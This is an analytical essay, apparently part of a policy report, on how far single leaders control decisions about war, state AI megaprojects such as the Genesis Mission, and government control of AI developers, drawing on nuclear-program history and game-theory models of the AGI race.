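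Some of what the government did was nobody's choice. On October 4 officials approved a spy flight over western Cuba, where they suspected missiles, but the successful flight did not take place until October 14. During those ten days, the State Department pressed for less risky methods, and the Air Force and the CIA argued over whose pilots should fly. Allison describes government action as a collage of such pieces, and thinks that once organizations have shaped the problem and the options, the leader's formal choice is "almost always anti-climactic". In this view, leaders can disturb what large organizations do but cannot really control it.

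If Allison is right, authority over war is less concentrated than it looks, and the contrast with AI development is a matter of degree. But he probably goes too far. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, ask why a president would need to bargain with officials he appointed and can dismiss. They cite the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who pointed out that the president chooses most of the important players and sets the rules. They also distinguish disagreement about goals from disagreement about how to reach them. Kennedy's advisers may all have wanted the same thing and argued only about what would work, in which case they were giving advice rather than bargaining.

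Even in the case of the air strike, the president's character could have changed the decision. When Kennedy asked again on October 21, the Air Force commander said he could guarantee no more than 90 percent effectiveness. A president more willing to accept the remaining risk could have heard the same briefing and ordered the attack.

Bendor and Hammond accept that subordinates can sometimes constrain a president, because they have supporters in Congress or because they know more than he does. A personalist ruler has less to fear from an official's outside supporters, since no independent legislature protects the official. But the ruler depends on subordinates for information at least as much as a president does, and their fear of the ruler makes that information worse. War under a personalist ruler is therefore closer to one person's choice than Kennedy's blockade was, though officials who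 are afraid to speak may still shape which options the ruler believes are available.

### Leaders can matter without a decision point

Economic growth is a good test of whether leaders affect slow processes, because it comes from the choices of millions of firms, workers and officials, and no ruler can order it. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) reports average growth rates for 176 countries from 1961 to 2010. Growth averaged 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.31 percent in institutionalized autocracies and 1.37 percent in personalist ones. Over fifty years, a gap of one percentage point compounds to a 64 percent difference in income.

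Raw averages could mislead because personalist rulers may be more common in countries with other problems, so Blattman and colleagues follow the same countries through changes of regime and adjust for the economic downturns that often precede them. They repeat the analysis with eight sets of income data, eight definitions of autocracy and six measures of personalism. In their main comparison with democracy, autocracy as a whole is associated with a clear loss of income under only five of the eight definitions, but wherever a loss appears, it is concentrated in the personalist regimes. They caution against drawing strong conclusions about cause and effect from comparisons between countries.

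Much of the likely explanation involves no dramatic decision. People invest less when a ruler could seize their property and no party or legislature would stop it. A ruler who depends on a small circle may pay off its members instead of funding schools and roads. In the example of the 100 steps, 95 never reach the ruler, but such a ruler would affect many of them through appointments, budgets and fear.

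Still, growth is not purely a case of slow influence. Blattman and colleagues also find that conflict may account for part of the loss, and they suggest that personalist rulers may choose worse investment projects. A few disastrous orders could explain some of the apparently gradual decline. The study measures the leader's position rather than temperament, so it is not evidence that risk appetite affects growth.

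Unchecked rulers start more disputes but preside over less economic growth. If both patterns carried over to AI, a personalist regime would develop AI more slowly than other countries and take bigger risks with whatever AI it had. The prediction of slower development is especially uncertain, because a government can spend heavily on one favored technology while the rest of the economy stagnates.

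### When several leaders can each act alone

So far only one leader has faced the choice. Suppose instead that any of five states could take the same dangerous step, and that each independently has a 10 percent chance of taking it. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent, so the chance that at least one acts is 41 percent. If one of the five leaders has a 30 percent chance of acting, that chance rises to 54 percent.

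*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that one agent can take a harmful step even if everyone means well. In the paper's model, each agent acts only if it estimates that the step would be good for the world as a whole, but every estimate contains some random error. The step goes ahead if the most optimistic agent approves, however many others oppose it. Suppose the step is harmful, with a true value of −1, and a typical error is about 1 in either direction. A single agent would wrongly go ahead about 16 percent of the time, but with four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50 percent.

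This changes which leaders deserve attention. If only one state has the capability, replacing a leader who has a 10 percent chance of acting with one who has a 30 percent chance raises the chance that someone acts by 20 percentage points. If five states have it and each leader starts at 10 percent, the same replacement adds only 13 points, because one of the others might have acted anyway. Each leader's character therefore matters somewhat less when more states are capable, but the average leader is a poor guide to what will happen, because the step needs only one willing leader.

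These figures assume that the leaders decide independently. If all five relied on the same intelligence and would make the same mistake, either all of them would act or none would, and the 41 percent could fall to 10 percent. Rivalry can raise the chance instead, since a leader who expects someone else to move first may hurry. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, an example in Bostrom and colleagues, realized in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce an enormously powerful explosion, and at first decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues about his idea, which set off Britain's atomic project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

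Sharing authority has the opposite effect when everyone has to agree. If a project needs the consent of five officials and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing, there is a 41 percent chance that someone blocks it. The number of people involved is a poor measure of how concentrated authority is, so it is better to ask whether each person can act alone or only refuse.

The same arithmetic helps explain why one refusal rarely stops a technology. Bendor and Hammond use it to describe the Polaris missile program, in which the US Navy had several teams work independently on a key component so that at least one would finish on time. If five AI developers each have a 50 percent chance of finding some new training method, the chance that at least one finds it is 97 percent, so a chief executive who declines to look for it can do little to prevent its discovery.

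In principle, leaders tempted to act could correct for the curse by asking why nobody else has acted and treating that restraint as evidence that the step is a bad idea. In one version of the model, where good and bad steps are equally common, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. Governments may find this hard to apply. A rival may be holding back because it would gain less from the step, which is little evidence of whether the step is wise. National laws don't solve the problem either, because the country with the most favorable view of the step is the most likely to permit it.

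Bostrom and colleagues concede that deferring to the group has costs and that history may not support it. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. The case for deferring is stronger when nobody can reverse the step. If others can reverse it, the curse mostly leads to wasted effort, although they may notice the harm too late.

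### What the game models of the AGI race leave out

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, often reduces the whole AI race to one decision per country. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. In the report's model, two countries choose at the same moment between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks, and exactly one of them will reach AGI first.

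Call the payoff for coming first *F* and the payoff for coming second *S*. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance *x* of winning, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for the danger of a disaster. Accelerating against a rival that keeps to the baseline therefore pays when

(0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *S*) > *c*.

Let *F* be 100, *S* be 40 and *x* be 0.3, so the left side is 12. The table shows one country's expected payoff for two sizes of the shared cost.

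| This country | Its rival | Payoff if the cost is 10 | Payoff if the cost is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 70 | 70 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 72 | 67 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 60 | 55 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 48 | 43 |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does, so both end up with 60 when they could have had 70. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 15, neither wants to accelerate if the other keeps to the baseline, but each still accelerates if it expects the other to. This is a coordination game, and the outcome depends on whether they can trust each other.

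The model shows how fear of a rival can produce a race that neither side wants. But it represents thousands of real choices as one, which makes "accelerate" look like an order that a president can give on a particular day. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace and companies follow, and that both countries see the same risks and rewards. They acknowledge that real development is incremental, and list private firms, additional countries and differing perceptions among the things a fuller model would include.

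A repeated version of the game comes closer to this. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries benefit from ordinary progress. Suppose the cost is 10, which made the single-choice game a prisoner's dilemma, and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. Neither country then gains by committing to acceleration while the other stays at the baseline, provided that the payoff from ordinary progress is about 0.22 higher per round at the baseline than after breaking away. Restraint can therefore be much easier when the countries face a series of choices instead of one.

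Repeating a choice does not always encourage cooperation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a case in which the United States and China each choose once. Cooperation would bring the most growth, but both choose sabotage. Adding repeated play makes the competition worse, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Cooperation becomes more plausible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control. Sabotage and preemptive strikes are also much closer to real decision points than a general policy of going faster, because somebody has to order them.

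The model of Abraham and colleagues treats each country as a single player, with no distinction between what the country loses and what its leader loses. That distinction matters because both countries can end up racing if just one leader is insulated from the loss. Suppose the shared cost is 15, so that both countries could safely keep to the baseline, but one leader would feel only half of it. For that leader the cost is 7.5, which is less than 12, so they accelerate whatever the rival does. The other leader feels the full cost, but will bear it anyway once the rival has accelerated, so they also accelerate, getting 55 instead of the 43 they would get by holding back.

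## Launching a state AI megaproject

The game models reduce a country's AI policy to one choice between a fast pace and a slow one. The closest real decision is whether to launch a state megaproject, because a president or party leader can order one on a particular day. No government has announced a megaproject to build AGI, so the best evidence comes from earlier programs, especially those that built nuclear weapons.

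### From proposal to point of no return

Scientists or officials usually propose the project, after smaller research efforts have made it look possible. The leader approves it and puts someone in charge. A legislature, a finance ministry or a secret fund then has to provide the money, often for years. The project becomes hard to undo only later, when factories are running, thousands of people depend on them for work and rivals have started to respond.

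A leader can stop a megaproject at several points, so the first approval is a smaller gamble than it looks. Suppose a program costs 100, would be worth 200 if it worked, and has a 40 percent chance of working. A leader who had to commit the full 100 at the start could expect to lose 20, and would refuse if they weighed gains and losses equally. Now suppose the first 5 pays for research that shows whether the program will work. The leader then has a 40 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 60 percent chance of losing 5, for an expected gain of 37. Even a leader who counts losses double would fund the research. An observer can therefore learn little about a leader's appetite for risk from the decision to start.

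The calculation depends on getting a clear answer from research before the expensive stage. That is reasonable to expect when the question is whether a device will work, but less so when it is whether an AI system will be safe, because some dangers may appear only once the system is powerful enough to cause harm.

### Four launches

Franklin Roosevelt approved the American atomic bomb in stages. In October 1939 he received a letter from Albert Einstein warning that Germany might build such a weapon, and set up a small committee on uranium. On October 9, 1941, Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of the government's wartime research, told him that British scientists thought a bomb was feasible. Roosevelt told Bush to speed up the research but not to build any plants without coming back to him. In June 1942 he approved construction, with about $85 million for the first year, and in December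 he approved a plan costing about $500 million. The project eventually cost about $2 billion.

Roosevelt limited decisions about the atomic bomb to himself and a handful of advisers, and the War Department hid the spending from almost all of Congress. But two years of research in Britain and the United States had shaped the proposal before he saw it, and most wartime presidents who feared a German bomb would probably have approved it. His caution in 1941 is also a good example of how to gather information before making a large commitment.

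The Manhattan Project was harder to stop than to start. By the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, which removed the original reason for the project. Joseph Rotblat, whose fear of Germany had helped to start the British effort, left the American laboratory at Los Alamos, but nearly everyone else stayed. In March 1945 James Byrnes, one of Roosevelt's senior officials, warned him that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed after costing so much, which gave Roosevelt a reason to finish it.

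The Soviet program also began well before its famous decree. Stalin's government restarted uranium research in 1942 and gave the physicist Igor Kurchatov a laboratory the following year, while spies supplied details of the British and American work. The effort stayed small until the United States destroyed Hiroshima. Two weeks later, on August 20, 1945, the decree created a special committee under Lavrenty Beria, the former head of the secret police, with authority over the money, labor and factories the project needed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

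Almost any Soviet leader would have wanted a bomb after Hiroshima. Stalin's personal contribution was to make it a priority in a country ruined by war. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, a member of the committee, objected to Beria's methods and wanted a cheaper route than copying the Americans. After he complained to Stalin in writing, he lost his place on the committee and then his institute. A leadership that took such objections seriously might have built the same weapon more slowly and with less harm to its people.

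Mao Zedong decided to seek nuclear weapons at a meeting of senior Communist Party leaders on January 15, 1955, where scientists showed them a sample of Chinese uranium ore. The United States had hinted at using nuclear weapons in the Korean War, and a crisis with Taiwan was under way. Mao made the decision early in the process, when China had little nuclear research of its own and relied on promises of Soviet help. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013), in *When Leaders Matter*, trace the decision to Mao's years as a rebel, which left him determined not to depend on great powers. They think China would probably have sought the bomb even without the crises in Korea, Indochina and the Taiwan Strait.

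The 1955 meeting did not settle whether China would build a bomb. The Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960, during a famine in China, and in 1961 Chinese leaders argued over whether the country could afford to continue. They went ahead, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The 1961 choice looks more like a gamble than the 1955 one, because by then the leaders knew what the project cost and that they would have to finish it alone.

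Deng Xiaoping's approval of the 863 program, a plan for civilian and military high technology, seems to be the quickest of the four. On March 3, 1986, four senior scientists wrote to China's leaders about the American plan for a missile shield in space and a European research program called Eureka, and urged China to keep up. Deng, who led the country without being head of the Party or the government, approved the idea two days later and asked for a quick decision, but he had approved only the preparation of a plan. More than 200 experts then spent months choosing the fields, which included information technology, and the leadership approved the program that November with a budget of about 10 billion yuan.

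Deng could get the proposal past the bureaucracy quickly, but scientists wrote it and the bureaucracy decided most of its contents. Nobody took much of a risk, because if one field disappointed, officials could move its money to another.

All four leaders were reacting to another country's project, real or imagined. A leader's choice may therefore have its largest effect abroad, by giving a rival a reason to begin. None of the four, not even Roosevelt, had to persuade a legislature or the public before starting.

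### Do unchecked leaders start more nuclear programs?

Four cases that ended in a launch cannot show which leaders are likely to launch, because they leave out every leader who declined. Two statistical studies of nuclear weapons include both groups.

Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks argue in *Making It Personal* (2014) that personalist dictators have stronger motives to seek nuclear weapons and fewer people to stop them. One motive is the ruler's own survival. A strong conventional army could overthrow the ruler, whereas a nuclear program gives military power to scientists. A finished bomb also discourages foreign intervention.

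The draft that Way and Weeks (2012) circulated before publication covers 1946 to 2009. It mostly measures personalism with the same eight questions that Weeks used to study militarized disputes. It takes the dates of nuclear programs from two existing lists and repeats the analysis with each. South Africa's program starts in 1974 on Singh and Way's list and in 1971 on Jo and Gartzke's. Singh and Way's list includes Egypt and Libya and leaves out Sweden and Yugoslavia, while Jo and Gartzke's does the reverse.

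Personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 7 percent of their years on the first list and 5.4 percent on the second, compared with 2.1 and 2.7 percent for all other regimes. Way and Weeks adjust for military capability, wealth and the number of neighboring states, a proxy for how dangerous a country's surroundings are. Their main models leave out past conflicts, which personalist rule may have caused. Among countries with economies large enough to make a program plausible, the odds of pursuing the bomb in a given year are about five times as high under a personalist regime on the first list, and about six times as high on the second.

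These odds are a poor guide to launches because they count every year in which a program continues. Singh and Way list Libya as pursuing nuclear weapons from 1970 to 2003 without building one, so a single launch added decades of yearly observations. Way and Weeks therefore also estimate the chance that a country without a program starts one in a given year. In their basic model, that chance is about 2.5 times as high for personalist regimes.

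That number is the most relevant one, but it rests on very few events. One list has 17 nuclear program starts and the other 15, and in some versions the result is significant only at the 10 percent level. The two most famous starts, Roosevelt's approvals and Stalin's decree, came before 1946 and so fall outside the period. Personalist rulers seem more likely to start nuclear programs, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

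### Former rebels and the bomb

Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz study the leader's past instead of the regime. Their manuscript covers 1,322 leaders from 1945 to 2000 and defines a former rebel as anyone who had tried to overthrow a government before taking office. This broad definition includes Mao and Stalin, but also Charles de Gaulle, for fighting the German occupation of France, and the nonviolent Jawaharlal Nehru. As they expected, former rebels were much more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. In their model, the yearly probability of doing so is nearly 25 percent for former rebels and about 4 percent for otherwise similar leaders.

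Both percentages are higher than the true rate for a typical leader because they describe someone with no earlier years of restraint in office. Leaders pursued nuclear weapons in only about 3 percent of all the years in the data. The ratio between the two percentages, about six to one, is more informative than the percentages themselves.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz take the programs' dates from another existing list and then work out which leader was responsible. India's program began in 1964, a year with three prime ministers, and they assign it to the third, Lal Bahadur Shastri. They date Mao's pursuit of a bomb from 1956, a year after the meeting at which he chose to build one. Roosevelt appears only in 1945, because the data begin then. The same table lists six French prime ministers between 1954 and 1958, all of them former rebels. These short-lived governments probably continued a program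 already under way rather than each taking a separate gamble.

The result also holds in a separate model that covers only the start of nuclear programs. Former rebels' estimated odds of starting a program are about ten times those of other leaders, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 3 to 38. *The Unexpected Factor That Predicts Nuclear Proliferation* (2015), the researchers' summary of the published article, keeps the main conclusion that former rebels are more likely to want the bomb.

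In another of their models, which includes both rebel experience and personalist rule, rebel experience multiplies the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons by about seven and personalist rule by about three, although the second estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. This is some of the best available evidence that a leader's character or experience matters separately from the lack of checks. It is in tension with the finding that, in states on the threshold of a bomb, position seemed to matter more than attitudes.

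Rebel experience is still an imperfect measure of willingness to take risks. Fuhrmann and Horowitz think that former rebels accept more danger, but also that they distrust allies and want their own weapons. Mao had won against long odds, so he may have believed that plans others considered reckless were safe.

The statistics also make it easy to overlook how much officials can do without the leader, including creating an option that the leader later appears to choose. Fuhrmann and Horowitz know of no country that made a sustained effort to build nuclear weapons without its leader's support, but they report that members of India's Atomic Energy Commission decided to build a small reactor in 1969 without asking Prime Minister Indira Gandhi.

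### Pride, fear and tall buildings

The political scientist Jacques Hymans doubts that leaders who decide to build nuclear weapons are calculating the odds. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans 2006), he starts from the fact that many more countries could build these weapons than have done so. Most of these countries have rivals, want prestige and have scientists or officers who would benefit from a program. If those motives were enough, there would be many more nuclear powers. Hymans concludes that most leaders do not want the bomb, and that the few who do are "oppositional nationalists", who see their nation as naturally at odds with an enemy and at least that enemy's equal. This view makes them both afraid and proud.

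The book's second chapter, *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, describes acquiring the bomb as "a leap in the dark". It borrows from the political scientist Ole Holsti a list of five settings in which a leader's basic beliefs have the most influence on policy:

- The situation is ambiguous.
- Standard procedures do not cover it.
- The decision belongs to people at the top who face few constraints.
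- Events have taken the government by surprise.
- The plan reaches far into the future.

Hymans thinks that at least four of these usually apply to a decision to build nuclear weapons, and that surprise occasionally does not. In India in 1965, the political scientist Stephen Cohen listed 34 arguments about the bomb that were circulating among the elite. Many came in opposing pairs that laboratory research could not have settled, such as whether the bomb would deter an attack or invite one, and whether it was cheap or expensive.

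In 1941 nobody knew whether an atomic bomb would work. Experiments could answer that question, so Roosevelt could proceed by stages. By 1965 everyone knew that bombs worked, and the uncertainty was about how other countries would react. A project to build AGI would involve both kinds of uncertainty. Staged research might show whether the technology was possible, but a leader would still have to guess how rivals would respond and whether anyone could control the result.

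Hymans's theory leaves little room for risk appetite, because an oppositional nationalist sees the bomb as a necessity rather than a bad gamble to accept. The evidence comes from only four countries (France, Australia, Argentina and India), and it is hard to establish how a leader felt about the nation independently of what the leader did. Still, the theory is a useful warning that a leader, even one who was cautious about everything else, may launch an AGI project out of pride.

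Pride can also produce projects that are merely wasteful. Gjerløw and Knutsen (2019), in *Leaders, Private Interests, and Socially Wasteful Projects*, study buildings taller than 150 meters. Their data cover 4,704 skyscrapers built since 1900 in more than 150 countries, according to *Quick quiz*, their article for Good Authority. Autocracies build more skyscrapers than democracies do, and the difference also appears within a single country as it becomes more or less democratic. A working paper covered in The Week's *Towering ambition* put the gap between the least free states and strong democracies at 1.6 new skyscrapers a year.

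Skyscrapers in autocracies also have more unused height above the top occupied floor. In Dubai's Burj Khalifa, 244 of the 828 meters are unused. Democracies build more skyscrapers as they become richer and more urban, while autocracies build about as many in poor or rural societies as in rich or urban ones. Gjerløw and Knutsen attribute much of the difference to a freer press in democracies, and find no sign that stronger legislatures contribute.

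The study compares autocracies with democracies, so it cannot show whether personalist rulers are worse than other autocrats. It also covers skyscrapers, which carry no risk of national disaster. The finding about the press is the most relevant to AI because a government can hide an AI project but not a tower. A democracy that classified its project would lose press scrutiny, which seems to be the most effective restraint.

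### What the United States has launched

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but could not start a program itself, used its first recommendation to urge Congress to fund an effort to reach AGI first, like the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. AI, cloud and data center companies would get contracts lasting several years, and the Defense Department would give them priority for scarce supplies. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which created a new industry, the plan would have paid existing companies to go faster.

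A year later, on November 24, 2025, President Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Trump 2025), an order that calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". McKenzie (2025) reported for the American Institute of Physics that officials were also comparing the effort's scale to that of the Apollo program.

The order's commands are much more modest. The secretary of energy must connect government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a shared platform for researchers. The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems, 90 days to identify available computers and 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one problem. The order covers scientific models and AI agents that run experiments, but it does not tell anyone to build AGI. It has rules on cybersecurity and on vetting users, but none on what to do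 if a model turns out to be dangerous.

The order also provides no money. It repeatedly makes its instructions "subject to available appropriations", meaning Congress must have provided the funds. In *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, reports that the Energy Department first awarded $320 million for the platform and offered another $294 million for research teams, mostly from its regular budget. A 2025 budget law supplied some of the rest, with $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the agency that looks after nuclear weapons. FedScoop also reported that Darío Gil, the mission's director, said the department was using money already appropriated for 2026 to start much of the work.

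The president's 2027 budget request included $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum technology that would support the Genesis Mission. When IFP wrote, the House of Representatives had signaled that it would not provide the extra money. The same request, set out in the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, would cut the department's Office of Science from $8.25 billion to about $7.14 billion. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil rejected claims that the department was diverting research funds to Genesis.

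The mission has since grown. In July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* described commitments from more than 15 agencies, for purposes ranging from childhood cancer to nuclear weapon parts. The announcement does not separate new money from old. On the same day, the Department of Energy (2026) reported more than $800 million in promised support from outside partners, including computing power and access to AI models. By October, the first year's projects totaled 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI.

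Genesis can therefore be traced to one signed decision on a known date, but it is not much like a gamble by one leader. The Biden administration had planned a similar program that never got started, and IFP found that the first 26 problems came largely from research already under way at the national laboratories. IFP points out that the Manhattan Project, by contrast, had one goal. Another president might have chosen a different name and moved more slowly, but many of the same scientists would have done much the same work. A successor could cancel the mission and lose little besides the research itself.

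### What is known about China

None of the decisions China published in 2025 launched a Manhattan Project for AI either. In January state investors set up a 60-billion-yuan (about $8 billion) fund for AI companies. In April President Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top policy committee, that China should use its "whole-nation system" to become self-reliant in AI, including in advanced chips. The term refers to the state's ability to direct companies, universities and money toward one goal, as it did to build China's atomic bomb.

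In August the government issued the "AI Plus" plan, which aims to spread AI through science, industry, public services and daily life, and sets targets for how widely people should be using it by 2027 and 2030. The Party's proposals for the five-year plan covering 2026 to 2030, published in October, included AI Plus and called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies. These documents emphasize using AI and making the hardware, where American export controls have hurt most. None of them orders a single, centrally run project to build AGI.

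It is difficult to tell how much of this is Xi's own choice. Ministries, local governments and state funds had promoted AI for years, and the public record rarely shows who proposed or opposed a policy. A secret project could also exist. Outsiders did not learn the details of the January 1955 meeting until decades later. But a large AGI project would be harder to hide than the decision to start one, because it would need so many chips and so much electricity.

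### Whether a launch still matters

Roosevelt and Stalin launched projects that no private company could have paid for, but private companies are already paying for AI. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that five American companies had made future commitments of more than $3 trillion (*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*). The total comes from Bloomberg and includes some unrelated spending and leases of up to 30 years. Even so, it is about 600 times the federal commitments to Genesis and more than 80 times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. An American president who only added funds would change very little.

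A president could do more by combining what the companies already have. Suppose five developers own equal numbers of chips and a government uses all the chips for a single training run. That run could be five times as large as any one developer could manage alone. If the largest runs were already growing fourfold each year, pooling would achieve a run of that size about 14 months earlier than the companies would have by themselves. After that, the project would have to keep growing as fast as the companies had. It might not, since government projects are often slow to buy equipment and hire people.

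Fourteen months could matter a great deal if AI were close to improving itself, but could matter very little if Arbel and Tokson are right that knowledge spreads too quickly for any lead to last. Chinese companies have less money and fewer advanced chips, so a state decision to concentrate those resources in one place could make a larger difference there.

Pooling also changes who makes the later decisions. With five separate developers, any one reckless chief executive could take a dangerous step. A single project removes that danger within the country, but makes the character of the person in charge far more important. A cautious leader could slow the project down, which is very difficult for companies competing with each other. A bold leader would have more computing power than any single company and no domestic competitor to show that a safer approach was possible.

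A public American AGI project may have an even larger effect on other countries. It could persuade Chinese leaders to start their own, even if it did little to speed up American research. Some critics also think it would invite sabotage.

### How closely a launch resembles an order to attack

A crash program to build AGI and a program like Genesis give very different results on the five tests.

| Test | Crash program to build AGI | Genesis Mission |
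|---|---|---|
| Concentrated authority | High at the start, lower if a legislature must keep paying | Moderate: the president signs, but Congress and agencies control the money |
| A threshold | Clear if the state pools chips and staff, blurred if it only pays companies | Weak: much of the work had already begun |
| Recognized danger | High if advisers raise loss of control or a rival's reaction | Low: the main danger is waste |
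| Insulation | High for personalist rulers, and often substantial for others | Matters little, because failure would cost the leader little |
| Difficulty of reversal | Low at first, high once rivals respond or a powerful system exists | Low |

A lost war usually becomes obvious while the leader who started it is still in office, but a megaproject can take so long that the leader who launched it never faces the result. Roosevelt died three months before the first nuclear test, and China's test came nine years after Mao's meeting. An elected president with a fixed term may therefore be nearly as insulated from blame as a dictator, which narrows the difference between regimes. An AGI project might produce results within two or three years, which would widen the difference again.

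Secrecy also protects leaders from blame when a project fails. Muammar Gaddafi's nuclear program failed for more than thirty years, and he was still in power when he gave it up in 2003. A legislature would probably not have kept paying for a known failure for that long. Stalin did not have to fear blame either, because Beria and the scientists expected to be punished if the bomb didn't work.

A decision to launch a state megaproject is easier to reverse than the Manhattan Project suggests. Of the 16 countries that Fuhrmann and Horowitz list as pursuing nuclear weapons, at least five (Brazil, Iraq, Libya, South Korea and Yugoslavia) ended up without them. Sometimes the same leader who pursued the bomb gave up the effort, as Park Chung-hee of South Korea, a former rebel who had come to power in a coup, did in 1975 under American pressure. But the United States had enormous influence over South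 Korea, and no country has that much influence over the United States or China.

A leader's appetite for risk may show more clearly in the decision to continue a project than in the decision to start it. A cautious leader and a bold one can both approve a small, reversible first step. They are more likely to disagree later, when most of the money has been spent, the original reason has weakened and advisers can describe the danger in detail. Roosevelt reached that point in late 1944 and China's leaders in 1961, and both continued their projects.

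## Taking control of an AI developer

A government that wants its own advanced AI can take over a company that already has the engineers, chips and model weights, rather than launch a megaproject. It may not even need to own the company, because a big customer or a regulator can often get what it wants with a contract or a threat. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, points out that the word "nationalization" tends to obscure these differences.

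### From contracts to full ownership

The mildest form of control is a contract. The Pentagon can refuse to buy an AI system unless the developer accepts its terms. Unlike other customers, it can also exclude a company from its supply chain, which stops contractors from building the company's products into Pentagon systems. A 2018 law on procurement security lets the defense secretary do this within days if he declares the matter urgent. The company can then challenge the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington.

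The Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law, lets the president give orders to private companies for national defense. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two powers in Title I of the DPA. The government routinely uses the first to have its purchase orders filled ahead of others. With the second, it can make a company accept a contract and can control who gets the company's products. Presidents have rarely used the second power since the 1950s, so nobody knows how far it extends.

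Whether a company can refuse a government order depends largely on whether it already makes what the government is asking for. If the government wants the same AI model without the usual contractual limits, it can argue that only the terms of sale have changed. If it wants the company to retrain the model to remove its safety training, the result looks much more like a new product, and the regulations normally let companies refuse orders for those. Disobeying a valid order is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which it can do within days.

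The DPA does not let the government take ownership. The original act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. What remains of the act must be renewed regularly. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and the current stopgap funding law extends it only to December 11, 2026, according to *Division A*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of that law. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the government put its orders first only in declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A committee approved the bill 41 to 0. The president declares national emergencies himself, so the limit might not restrain a determined president.

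A government can also become a part-owner by agreement. In August 2025 the chipmaker Intel gave the United States a 10 percent stake in return for $8.9 billion in grants, most of which Congress had set aside for domestic chip manufacturing. *Wind of change*, by betterthanrandom, points out that the deal needed no new law and gave the government no seat on the board. The Defense Department has taken stakes in other companies, citing the DPA and a program for strengthening military suppliers as its authority. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, finds no clear basis for the stakes in either one. But a company that has agreed to a deal is unlikely to sue, so courts may never rule on whether the stakes are legal.

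Full seizure has the clearest constitutional basis but is the hardest option politically. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property if it pays "just compensation". A president who tried this without Congress would face a 1952 precedent. Harry Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later because Congress had not authorized the seizure.

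| Form of control | Who can order it in the United States | How quickly | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from military supply | The defense secretary | Days | An appeals court, after months |
| Compelled contracts under the DPA | The president or a department acting for the president | Days | Courts, sometimes within days, or Congress by letting the act lapse |
| Equity stake by agreement | The executive branch and the company | Weeks or months | Congress, or a later administration by selling |
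| Compulsory transfer of shares | Congress and the president | Months or years | Courts or a later Congress |
| Seizure of the company | Congress and the president, or possibly the president alone in an emergency | Days if the president acts alone | Courts, as in 1952 |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The frontier developer Anthropic sold its AI model Claude to the Pentagon under a contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack without human control. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts within 180 days.

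Officials were also uneasy about an incident involving a contractor. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, describes a Pentagon memorandum about an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum, took this as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Press reports in the court record linked the incident to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

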